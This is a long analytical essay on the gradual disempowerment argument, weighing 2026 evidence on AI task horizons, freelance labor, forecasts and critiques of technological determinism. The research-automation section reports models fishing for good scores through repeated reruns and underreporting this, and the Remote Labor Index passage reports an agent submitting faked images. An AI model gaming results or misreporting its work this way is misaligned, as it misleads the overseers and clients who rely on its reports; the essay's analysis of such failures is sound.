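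This route requires much less of AI than the capability premise does, but the study supports it only to a limited extent. Potential disempowerment was most common in conversations about private life. By Anthropic's count, it occurred in about 3% of conversations about law and government, about 1.2% of those about business and finance, and almost none of those about software development. The study also didn't measure whether disempowered users outcompeted anyone.

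Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought, and users usually asked for the judgments and scripts it gave them. If a chatbot tells one person that the neighbors are spying on him and another that she is a prophet, both may be worse off, but society hasn't moved in any particular direction. Humanity would lose more influence if chatbots pushed millions of people the same way, and the study didn't test for that.

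Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured, and say that it could happen with or without situational disempowerment. A user who regrets sending a message Claude wrote for her can write the next one herself. Under gradual disempowerment, a government might no longer have any reason to read her message, even if it said exactly what she meant.

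### What survives a weaker capability premise

If AI never replaces workers in more than 95% of jobs, the most defensible version of the argument is that most people could lose their leverage over the state. For that to happen, governments would need other sources of revenue and some way to contain revolts, but they could still need millions of workers. Humanity's share of influence could also fall sharply, because AI could make most important decisions before robots could do most physical work. People in essential jobs could still reverse that by refusing to cooperate, if they could organize.

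For all people to permanently lose control, AI would have to do the mining, repair and soldiering on which its own existence depended, unless perhaps people were coerced into doing that work. It would not have to replace every priest or athlete.

The weaker version could still describe an existential catastrophe. If a small group ruled everyone else forever, most of humanity would have lost its future even though people were still in charge. Forethought warns that such rulers could use AI to stay in power indefinitely and to replace even their own supporters. But as long as the rulers needed grid technicians and chip makers, they would have to keep those people cooperative, and any falling-out could give everyone else a chance to regain some influence. The rulers could remove that risk only by automating the remaining jobs, which would require the AI that the weaker premise rules out.

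## What AI could replace by late 2026, and what it had replaced

How much leverage people lose depends on what AI can do, whether employers use it, and whether they then need fewer people. By late 2026, these did not always go together. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, could finish some programming jobs that take a skilled person a week, but the best agent in a July test of paid freelance projects produced acceptable work only about one time in six. OpenAI was still hiring, even though it gave its own agents a great deal of work.

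### How long a task AI can finish

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists how the longest horizon grew.

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
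| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

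Equal multiples on this scale can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that AI has about as much trouble with a task that takes a person 2 minutes as with one that takes 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the jump from GPT-4 to o1 was in that easier range, so if anything this correction makes the gains since 2024 look more impressive.

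An AI with a horizon of a week fails half the test tasks of that length. Those tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite end, so the horizon doesn't show that AI can do a week of somebody's job. OpenAI's records of its own research are better evidence about ordinary work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

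Better models may not explain the whole increase, because researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to withhold tasks that agents fail at, and understate it if they began assigning harder ones.

Success also depended on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. A researcher who does both can hand over most of the monitoring but little of the coding, so OpenAI would still need her even if the agents' average success rate across her tasks were high.

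Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that tests like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. METR's results would suggest that AI can complete, with 80% success, tasks 33 times as long as those it managed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it managed at Google. The ratios are rough because Naam inferred the expected task lengths from the models' scores on a general index of capability, but only enormous errors could close the gap.

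### Work that is hard to check

AI companies owe much of their recent progress in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers and works best when a computer can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's November update included tasks of this sort. Models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

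*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models a whole research project. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

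On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5 didn't improve on the starting point.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Someone who understood the subject had to review the work to discover this, and that kind of checking reduces the labor an agent saves.

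Newer models whose training data probably included a description of the human method still did not match it, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying one out. This was a single project, though, and Owen and Bye think the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar split between engineering and judgment. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the people who wrote the papers rejected both results.

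AI has already beaten experts at persuasion, which also takes judgment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

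Debaters and canvassers are the right opponents for testing the prediction, but a donation is only roughly the right task. Although it costs money, many donors are glad they gave, unlike people who have been talked out of their savings. This evidence doesn't refute the prediction, but the prediction looks less likely to be right than it did in 2025. Ordinary persuasion may matter more for gradual disempowerment, since campaigns and advertisers could use AI for it without asking people to act against their own interests.

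### Paid projects and physical work

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on work that clients have bought. It consists of 240 projects by Upwork freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

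When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 passed on 16.1% and Opus 4.8, in second place, on 8.3%, according to *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report. The comparison favored Fable 5, which could spend up to $150 on each project while the others could spend only $50. US export controls also interrupted its test, so it attempted only 218 of the projects. If it had failed all the rest, its score would have been 14.6%.

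If every attempt had used its full $150 budget, Fable 5 would have cost about $930 for each acceptable result, while the projects were worth about $600 each on average. A client would also have had to identify the acceptable results, which AI couldn't do reliably. AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could catch this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

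Longer projects in the index were not reliably harder for AI, unlike longer programming projects. An agent that can finish a programming project that would take a person a week may therefore fail at an animation project that would take an afternoon, and METR's time horizons are a poor guide to how soon AI will be able to do other kinds of office work.

The index rose sixfold in nine months and may well have risen again since July. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

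All these tests involve work at a computer. Driving is one of the physical jobs most obviously at risk. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes Uber's warning that driverless taxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", but that is a prediction about one occupation. Success at office work is only indirect evidence that machines will be able to do the mining, building and repair that a self-sufficient AI economy would need.

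### Using AI without doing without people

AI can save labor even if it can't finish a job alone. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

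Random assignment makes this result more trustworthy than people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. But the experiment covered only one task, and progress on that task is easy to measure. Employers also won't necessarily want fewer programmers. A company with a fixed list of programs to speed up would need a little over half as many hours, but a company that had been putting off such work because it took too long might do much more of it.

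OpenAI still needs people, even though its researchers use AI heavily. In October, its median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but these are still large amounts of computing. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that use had recently been growing much faster than before.

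OpenAI asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The rest of the team still had plenty of work, however. Contributions to safety and alignment research grew by 77% between January and September, which OpenAI attributed partly to new hires, according to EconoTimes.

Few other employers are likely to use AI as heavily as OpenAI, which builds the agents, understands them and has a lot of programming for them to do. If even OpenAI still needs its researchers, sales of AI to hospitals or law firms are weak evidence that those employers need fewer people.

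### What happened to freelancers

Freelance work is a good place to look for early effects on jobs. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) points out that a client who no longer needs a freelancer can just not place an order, while an employer with permanent staff has to stop hiring or dismiss people. In early 2026, Upwork told investors that AI was noticeably reducing business in contracts of $500 or less. Such contracts pay for work like a poster, a few product descriptions or a routine translation, which is generally simpler than the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

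The data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million projects that clients posted on Upwork in 2025. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, with drops of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, while the whole market shrank by 19.1%.

AI may not be responsible for all of this, since clients could also have cut their spending or moved to other platforms. The larger drop in entry-level work is stronger evidence of AI's effect, because a general slump wouldn't obviously hit beginners hardest. It also fits the ability tests, which suggest that AI would replace simple projects first.

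SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a longer study of the same platform by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. They followed 49,610 freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. That is a much smaller drop than Vollna found, but Siddiq and Zhang studied completed contracts over five years, while Vollna counted new postings in a year when the models were much better.

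Siddiq and Zhang also studied what predicted whether a client would hire a freelancer. In the exposed kinds of work, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful as predictors, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients were giving price a little more weight relative to the freelancer's background.

AI may therefore reduce people's leverage by making them easier to replace with one another. If a mediocre translator using AI can produce nearly the same text as an excellent one, the excellent one can no longer insist on a higher fee, even though a person still does the job. The effect Siddiq and Zhang measured was small, but it doesn't require AI to complete any task by itself.

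New work has also appeared. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, although the average contract paid 13% less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, though both companies have an interest in that finding. Both results can be true if AI-related projects are bigger than other projects but pay less than they used to.

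Beginners may not be able to move into the new work. Clients ask for expert experience on nearly half of the AI-related IT projects on Upwork, and people used to gain that experience partly through the small contracts that are disappearing. Established freelancers can do very well. Huxiu describes a senior marketing consultant who used AI to take on twice as many clients and charged 20% more per hour.

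Freelancers are a small part of the workforce, and AI's effects take longer to appear in national figures. The St. Louis Fed's series on the US labor share ends in 2023, when the best model could do programming tasks that take a person about four minutes. More recent figures would also be hard to interpret, because the consultant's gains and the beginners' losses partly cancel out in an average, and employers can take years to reorganize around a new technology. In Korinek and Suh's model, labor's share can even rise as machines multiply, then collapse once machines can do the remaining tasks. A steady labor share in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the capability premise is false.

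### What the forecasts are about

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

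The main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their forecasts.

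A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but also to be cautious about the new one, because Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their model had been wrong. METR was also uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the speedup were close to 1.3-fold, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

Some of the same forecasters have previously predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later revised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario reached superintelligence by the end of 2027, and an error of that size could put that date off by only a year or two.

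Faster research at Anthropic is compatible with the failures that Owen and Bye observed. Agents that write code and watch experiments can speed up a laboratory's work while people decide what to try. A laboratory could fire all its people only if AI could make those decisions, and the evidence from late 2026 supports the forecast much less on that point.

Other predictions cover more kinds of work and have later dates. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the faster simulation by the economists Jones and Tonetti, machines take over the last essential tasks only around 2060.

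| Source | What AI would be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Survey of AI researchers | Every job, better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Every task that limits growth | Around 2060, if automation speeds up greatly |

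The last two rely on older evidence. The survey took place before any model could do an hour of programming, and Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 or earlier, so neither reflects the progress since. But much of the disagreement arises because the sources address different things. AI could replace researchers in 2027 and still be unable to replace roofers for many years, though Lifland and colleagues would presumably expect superhuman AI researchers to solve robotics quickly.

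Only the survey's question, which covers physical work and cost, closely matches the capability premise. Observation now supports the premise for much programming and for some small writing and design jobs. For the rest of office work, the premise remains a forecast supported by a steep trend, but the success rate was still about 16% in July. There is less evidence for the forecast that AI will do nearly all physical work, and no test in 2026 could show that AI will be able to do jobs that do not exist yet.

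## Whether the argument is technologically deterministic

Even a correct forecast of what AI will be able to do would not settle what people will do with it. Critics say that the gradual disempowerment argument skips this step and treats the loss of human influence as something technology brings about by itself. This charge of technological determinism covers several claims that can be true or false separately. MacIntyre (2015), in a philosophy thesis that finds determinism plausible, divides it into two logically independent claims, about whether technological change is inexorable and whether technology is autonomous. For AI, it helps to separate three:

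1. Ability: AI will become able to do nearly all human work, whatever society does.
2. Adoption: Once AI can do a job well and cheaply, institutions will use it, whatever people would prefer.
3. Effects: Once institutions use AI that widely, people will lose their influence, whatever laws and customs they have.

A country could in principle break this chain at any step. It could stop companies from building more capable AI, let them build it but keep it out of courts and armies, or use it everywhere and find another way to keep its government answerable to the public.

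The gradual disempowerment argument needs something like all three claims, but it doesn't obviously need the deterministic part of them, that the outcome will happen whatever people do. Someone can predict an outcome without believing that people are unable to prevent it, just as they can predict that a friend will be late without believing that she is unable to be on time.

### Jedlička's charge

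Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios are technologically deterministic, even though they discuss economics, politics and culture. His reason is that in these scenarios AI advances and society responds only in ways that make things worse. He distinguishes a strong form of determinism, in which society has no influence over technology, from a weaker one, in which society has some influence but technical progress still matters most.

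The feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe, such as the one between automation profits and lobbying, all reinforce themselves. Jedlička objects that the scenario leaves out loops that would slow disempowerment. For example, layoffs could turn voters against AI, and the politicians they elect could restrict it. This might happen even if AI didn't cause the layoffs, because people act on what they believe, as when a rumor of bankruptcy ruins a healthy bank.

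Jedlička also thinks the scenario includes too little conflict. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He thinks AI could similarly divide society between "AI-loyalists" who make their living from the AI industry and people who have lost work or independence because of it. Many of the people who lose work would be highly skilled professionals, who may be in a better position to organize than earlier displaced workers.

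Finally, Jedlička doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to cause "global and permanent" disempowerment. The United States has mostly relied on voluntary standards, the European Union has stricter laws and a tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party can closely control how companies use AI. Early political decisions can have lasting effects. In 1846, an act of Parliament settled a dispute over which railway gauge Britain should use. The United States had more than 20 incompatible gauges until the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one standard. But both countries ended up with a single gauge, so these cases are better evidence that politics can decide which technology becomes standard than that differences between countries will last.

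The complaint about feedback is overstated. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to defend themselves through laws and taxes, but predict that richer opponents will defeat them. Jedlička is right that they spend little time on this struggle and largely assume that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolution. However, his historical cases of resistance don't show that it succeeds, and he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Hollywood writers striking in 2023 did better, winning contractual limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed writers.

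A turbulent century could also end in disempowerment. Suppose the next century could go ten ways, and nine of them include riots, bans or wars over AI. If the riots fail and the bans lapse in most of these, most of them will still end in disempowerment. The argument can hold even if no single scenario is likely, as long as enough of them end this way.

Jedlička does not estimate how many would. He accepts that some paths lead to disempowerment, and that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. His critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but weaker reason to doubt that it would end in disempowerment.

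### What Kulveit and colleagues claim to avoid

Kulveit and colleagues do not assume sudden jumps in ability or scheming AI, but this does not show that their argument avoids determinism. A slow change can be as hard to stop as a fast one, and an AI that does only what its owners ask could spread as relentlessly as one with its own plans. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to avoid the assumption that AI will keep improving.

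*Gradual Disempowerment* is clearer about whether people can change course. It says that intervention is currently possible and proposes ways to intervene, though it describes some of these as stopgaps. There would be no reason to propose remedies if the outcome were fixed whatever anyone did. Jedlička points to the paper's phrase "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", which does make disempowerment sound like something that happens by itself. But the phrase can also mean what will happen unless people do enough to prevent it, and this reading fits the rest of the paper better.

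So Kulveit and colleagues are not determinists in the strong sense. They may still be in the weaker sense if they underestimate how much society affects what AI becomes able to do, whether institutions use it, or what happens to people when institutions use it.

### Whether AI's abilities depend on society

A purely conditional argument can't be deterministic about AI's abilities. Someone can believe that if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work, people will lose their influence, and also believe that governments could stop AI development tomorrow. Even someone who predicts that AI might well become that capable may simply expect people to keep funding AI research, without believing that they have no choice.

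Jedlička's complaint about method is more persuasive here. Most of the gradual disempowerment argument assumes that AI's abilities will rise and focuses on how institutions would respond, but those abilities depend partly on the responses. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides from a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that developers have already used up what models can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. If hospitals and building sites refused to use AI, its developers would lose the experience they needed to improve it.

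AI progress depends much less on adoption in programming and mathematics, where a model can practice without customers. Adoption matters more for physical work and for work that is hard to check, where the evidence that AI will replace people is also weakest. Society may therefore have the most influence over the abilities that are still in doubt.

Fear of AI could also change its development. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect the technology, possibly long before it arrives. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because it led people to stop AI development. He also describes a case where people ignore the warnings and the technology arrives anyway, and he doesn't say which is more likely. Governments and companies that consider stopping have to think about what their rivals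 will do.

### Competition as the driver of adoption

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite with approval, argued in 2015 that "technological determinism" is mostly a label critics use to dismiss certain claims. He uses the term for a family of claims that emphasize technology's independence from society and its power to shape society. He thinks these claims and opposing claims that emphasize human choice can each be right under different conditions, especially at different scales.

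A king in 1500 could refuse to buy cannon, perhaps because he disliked them or needed the support of knights. A historian would have to study him and his court to understand his decision. But if his neighbors then conquered him, the remaining kings would be the ones with cannon. Any one king's reasons for refusing would hardly affect whether cannon spread across the continent over a century.

Dafoe calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Economic and military competition restricts how societies and their technology can develop, because societies that depart from the competitive path fall behind. In this account, all the pressure comes from other people rather than from any will or momentum in technology itself.

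Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe apply a similar idea to how states treat their people in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). As Kulveit and colleagues report, they argue that a seemingly beneficial technology can make people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive. They write that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

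As an example of how this could work with AI, suppose two rival countries each spend a fifth of their income on schools and hospitals, partly because educated and healthy workers make them stronger. Once AI can do the workers' jobs, one country moves half of this money into weapons and data centers. Citizens of the other might vote to keep their hospitals, but every year their generals would warn that the rival was pulling ahead. Eventually the voters might give in, or their country might lose a war. People in this example make choices and fight over them, but both countries end up spending less on their people.

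This is a good reply to Jedlička, because competition could overcome resistance and reduce the differences between countries that he expects to last. But Dafoe presents competition as a reason some determinist claims are true, so the reply defends a limited form of determinism. It is limited because people can weaken competition, for instance through treaties.

### When competition forces adoption

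*Technological Change and the International System* tests part of this theory with 200 years of data on the technologies that countries adopted. Countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated among states, a condition that makes competition between them more intense. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption and seemed to help cause them. Governments' policies to promote new technology were also related to worries about foreign competition.

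After the US Navy pressured Japan into opening its ports in the 1850s, for example, Japan's rulers replaced the samurai with a conscript army and built railways and modern arsenals within a few decades.

These findings support the claim that competition speeds up adoption, but not the claim that every holdout eventually gives in. They also imply that competitive pressure varies, so it could ease if a few states became dominant. Because railways and electricity made workers more productive, it is harder to tell from such cases whether states would compete to adopt a technology that made most of their citizens unnecessary.

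Competition can spread a technology even when hardly anyone benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this happens in law and scientific research, where productivity gains from AI can lead to arms races that do society little good. If one side's lawyers use AI to file twice as many motions, the other side's lawyers may need AI to answer them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism, but their example fits Dafoe's mechanism well.

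They also give air traffic control as an example of an institution failing to adopt technology that would clearly help. It still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing. A likely reason is that airlines can't switch to a competing provider. Many of the institutions that matter most for people's influence, such as courts, tax offices and legislatures, also have no direct competitors at home. Pressure on them to adopt AI would come mainly from competition between countries, which is slower and less certain.

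Even countries that fall behind can often survive. Rendall, writing about international relations, notes that states as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive. Remaining a great power is much harder. A small country might therefore keep people in most roles for a long time, in which case disempowerment would not be global. But the great powers would have most of the world's weapons and computing, and the small country might stay independent only as long as they tolerated it.

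Rendall also argues that today's leading powers compete more aggressively than their security requires, largely because of beliefs rooted in their histories. If that is right, some of the pressure to adopt AI will come from what leaders believe about their rivals rather than from real danger. Leaders could change their minds, which leaves more room for choice than Dafoe's mechanism does by itself, although leaders who are wrong about the danger can still start a race.

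Competition explains less about culture. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Kulveit and colleagues also cite, fears that culture will drift in harmful directions because there is now too little selection among cultures to eliminate harmful norms. This is almost the opposite of the worry about states. Both could be right, but then no single theory of competition supports the whole gradual disempowerment argument.

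Where competition exists, it doesn't always hurt people. It has arguably favored states that treated their citizens well, and it would start to favor states that neglected them only if AI could do what those citizens do. A government that replaced its engineers with AI that couldn't do their jobs would fall behind, and its rivals would learn from the mistake. Competition is therefore a reason to expect institutions to use AI wherever it works better than people, but it isn't evidence that AI will work better almost everywhere.

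### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject determinism and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In their guide, they describe a long causal chain between what AI can do and how it affects society, and argue that people can intervene at many points along it. Narayanan's slides divide the chain into four stages, each with its own speed limits.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
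|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Researchers all pursue the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | AI code editors | Models are capable but unreliable | Experiments on how much AI helps users |
| Early adoption | Individuals create simple apps | People need time to learn | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Highly personalized software | Organizations, laws and norms must change | Economic statistics |

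Adaptation is often the slowest stage. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine. An AI lab can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this doesn't mean people will use it for anything important. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included tasks like transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

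Radiology shows that AI can become good at a job's tasks without replacing the people who do it. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, AI could pass a test of every task in a job and still not replace the person who does it.

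However, slow diffusion doesn't refute the capability premise, which is about what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that capability and adoption are separate. They expect AI's impacts to be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their theory. The rapid progress of 2026 therefore doesn't refute their view.

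The claim that competition will eventually lead institutions to adopt AI has no deadline, so slow diffusion does not refute it. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer have broad but delayed effects on military strength, partly because they first have to make the wider economy more productive. Two countries could compete intensely over AI for 30 years before either gained a military advantage from it. A country that adopted AI slowly would suffer little at first and might not realize how far behind it was.

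*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that a slow transformation can still be fundamentally different from earlier ones. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer that AI resembles past technologies from the claim that its impacts will be gradual. This is a fair warning against being reassured by slowness. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are only recommending that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

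The argument could still fail in two ways if AI spreads slowly. Some barrier to adoption might be permanent, perhaps because voters will never accept an AI judge. Or people might use the extra time well. If AI takes 50 years to spread instead of 5, a generation of workers could train for new jobs, and governments could try out several ways of protecting citizens who are no longer needed. Slow diffusion makes both outcomes more likely but doesn't guarantee either.

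Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they look. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. They say they don't know what will follow the world they describe. They could therefore be right about the next few decades, and Kulveit and colleagues could be right about what happens later.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. The speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic is a step in that direction. They answer that many limits on AI's power, such as regulation, lie outside the AI, so a better design can't remove them. That seems right about a law against AI judges, but less convincing about unreliability, which better AI could overcome.

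### Whether adoption has fixed effects

So far, forecasters have been much better at predicting AI's abilities than its effects on society. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about society, even in direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but as of 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought this had not happened. Few expected so many people to want AI companions. If forecasters can be right about the technology and still wrong about its effects, the technology alone probably does not determine them.

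*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) describes two opposite effects that very advanced AI could have on government. It builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to govern but society is strong enough to restrain it. AI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state much better surveillance and control, or by eroding the state's legitimacy until it can no longer govern.

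Competition between states has also had different effects in different settings. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that it led to large, decentralized empires in less dense systems of states and large, centralized states in denser ones. It also questions Charles Tilly's view that foreign competition made rulers extract more from their people, because rulers have reason to gather as many resources as they can with or without foreign rivals. If so, competition between states may explain less about the bargains between rulers and their subjects than Tilly thought.

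However, showing that AI's effects vary isn't enough to answer Kulveit and colleagues, because very different outcomes can all leave citizens with little influence, as despotic and failed states do. The critics need cases where people keep their influence after institutions stop needing their work. Even Norway is only a partial example, because its government still needed people's work and taxes.

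Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not put countries in this position, because institutions will need people for a different kind of work. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. Narayanan goes further, expecting most tasks to consist of either telling AI what to do or controlling it. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined almost all work. A farm worker from 1750 might not have recognized an office job as work, and people today may not see the jobs of 2075 as work either.

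*Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* questions this comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed brain power, and it isn't clear what work would be left for them if machines replaced that too. Supervising an AI is mental work, so an AI that could do nearly all mental work could presumably do most of the supervising.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on the capability premise. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world of advanced AI but exclude superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually conceived. Narayanan thinks people with good tools can stay competitive at most tasks because, unlike in chess, a computer's speed doesn't give it an overwhelming advantage. If he is right, institutions will still need human judgment. But if AI becomes a better supervisor than people, even slowly, his forecast loses its main support.

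Control work might also leave most people with little leverage. If one person could supervise 1,000 AI agents, a company that once employed 10,000 people might need only a few dozen supervisors. People could also keep these jobs after they stopped being useful in them. Suppose a bank employs 50 people to approve loans that an AI has already assessed. The bank has a reason to keep them as long as they catch mistakes that the AI misses. If they approve everything, or their changes make the decisions worse, the bank will keep them only because the law requires a human signature.

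## Ownership, votes and reserved jobs as sources of power without needed work

If AI could do every job more cheaply than a person and employers used it for all of them, labor's share of income would fall to almost nothing, but somebody would still receive the income. If people owned the machines, they could spend or invest the proceeds or use them to influence politics, and people who owned nothing might still have a vote. The gradual disempowerment argument therefore holds only if ownership and votes would not make up for the influence people used to get from their work.

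### Who receives the income when nobody works

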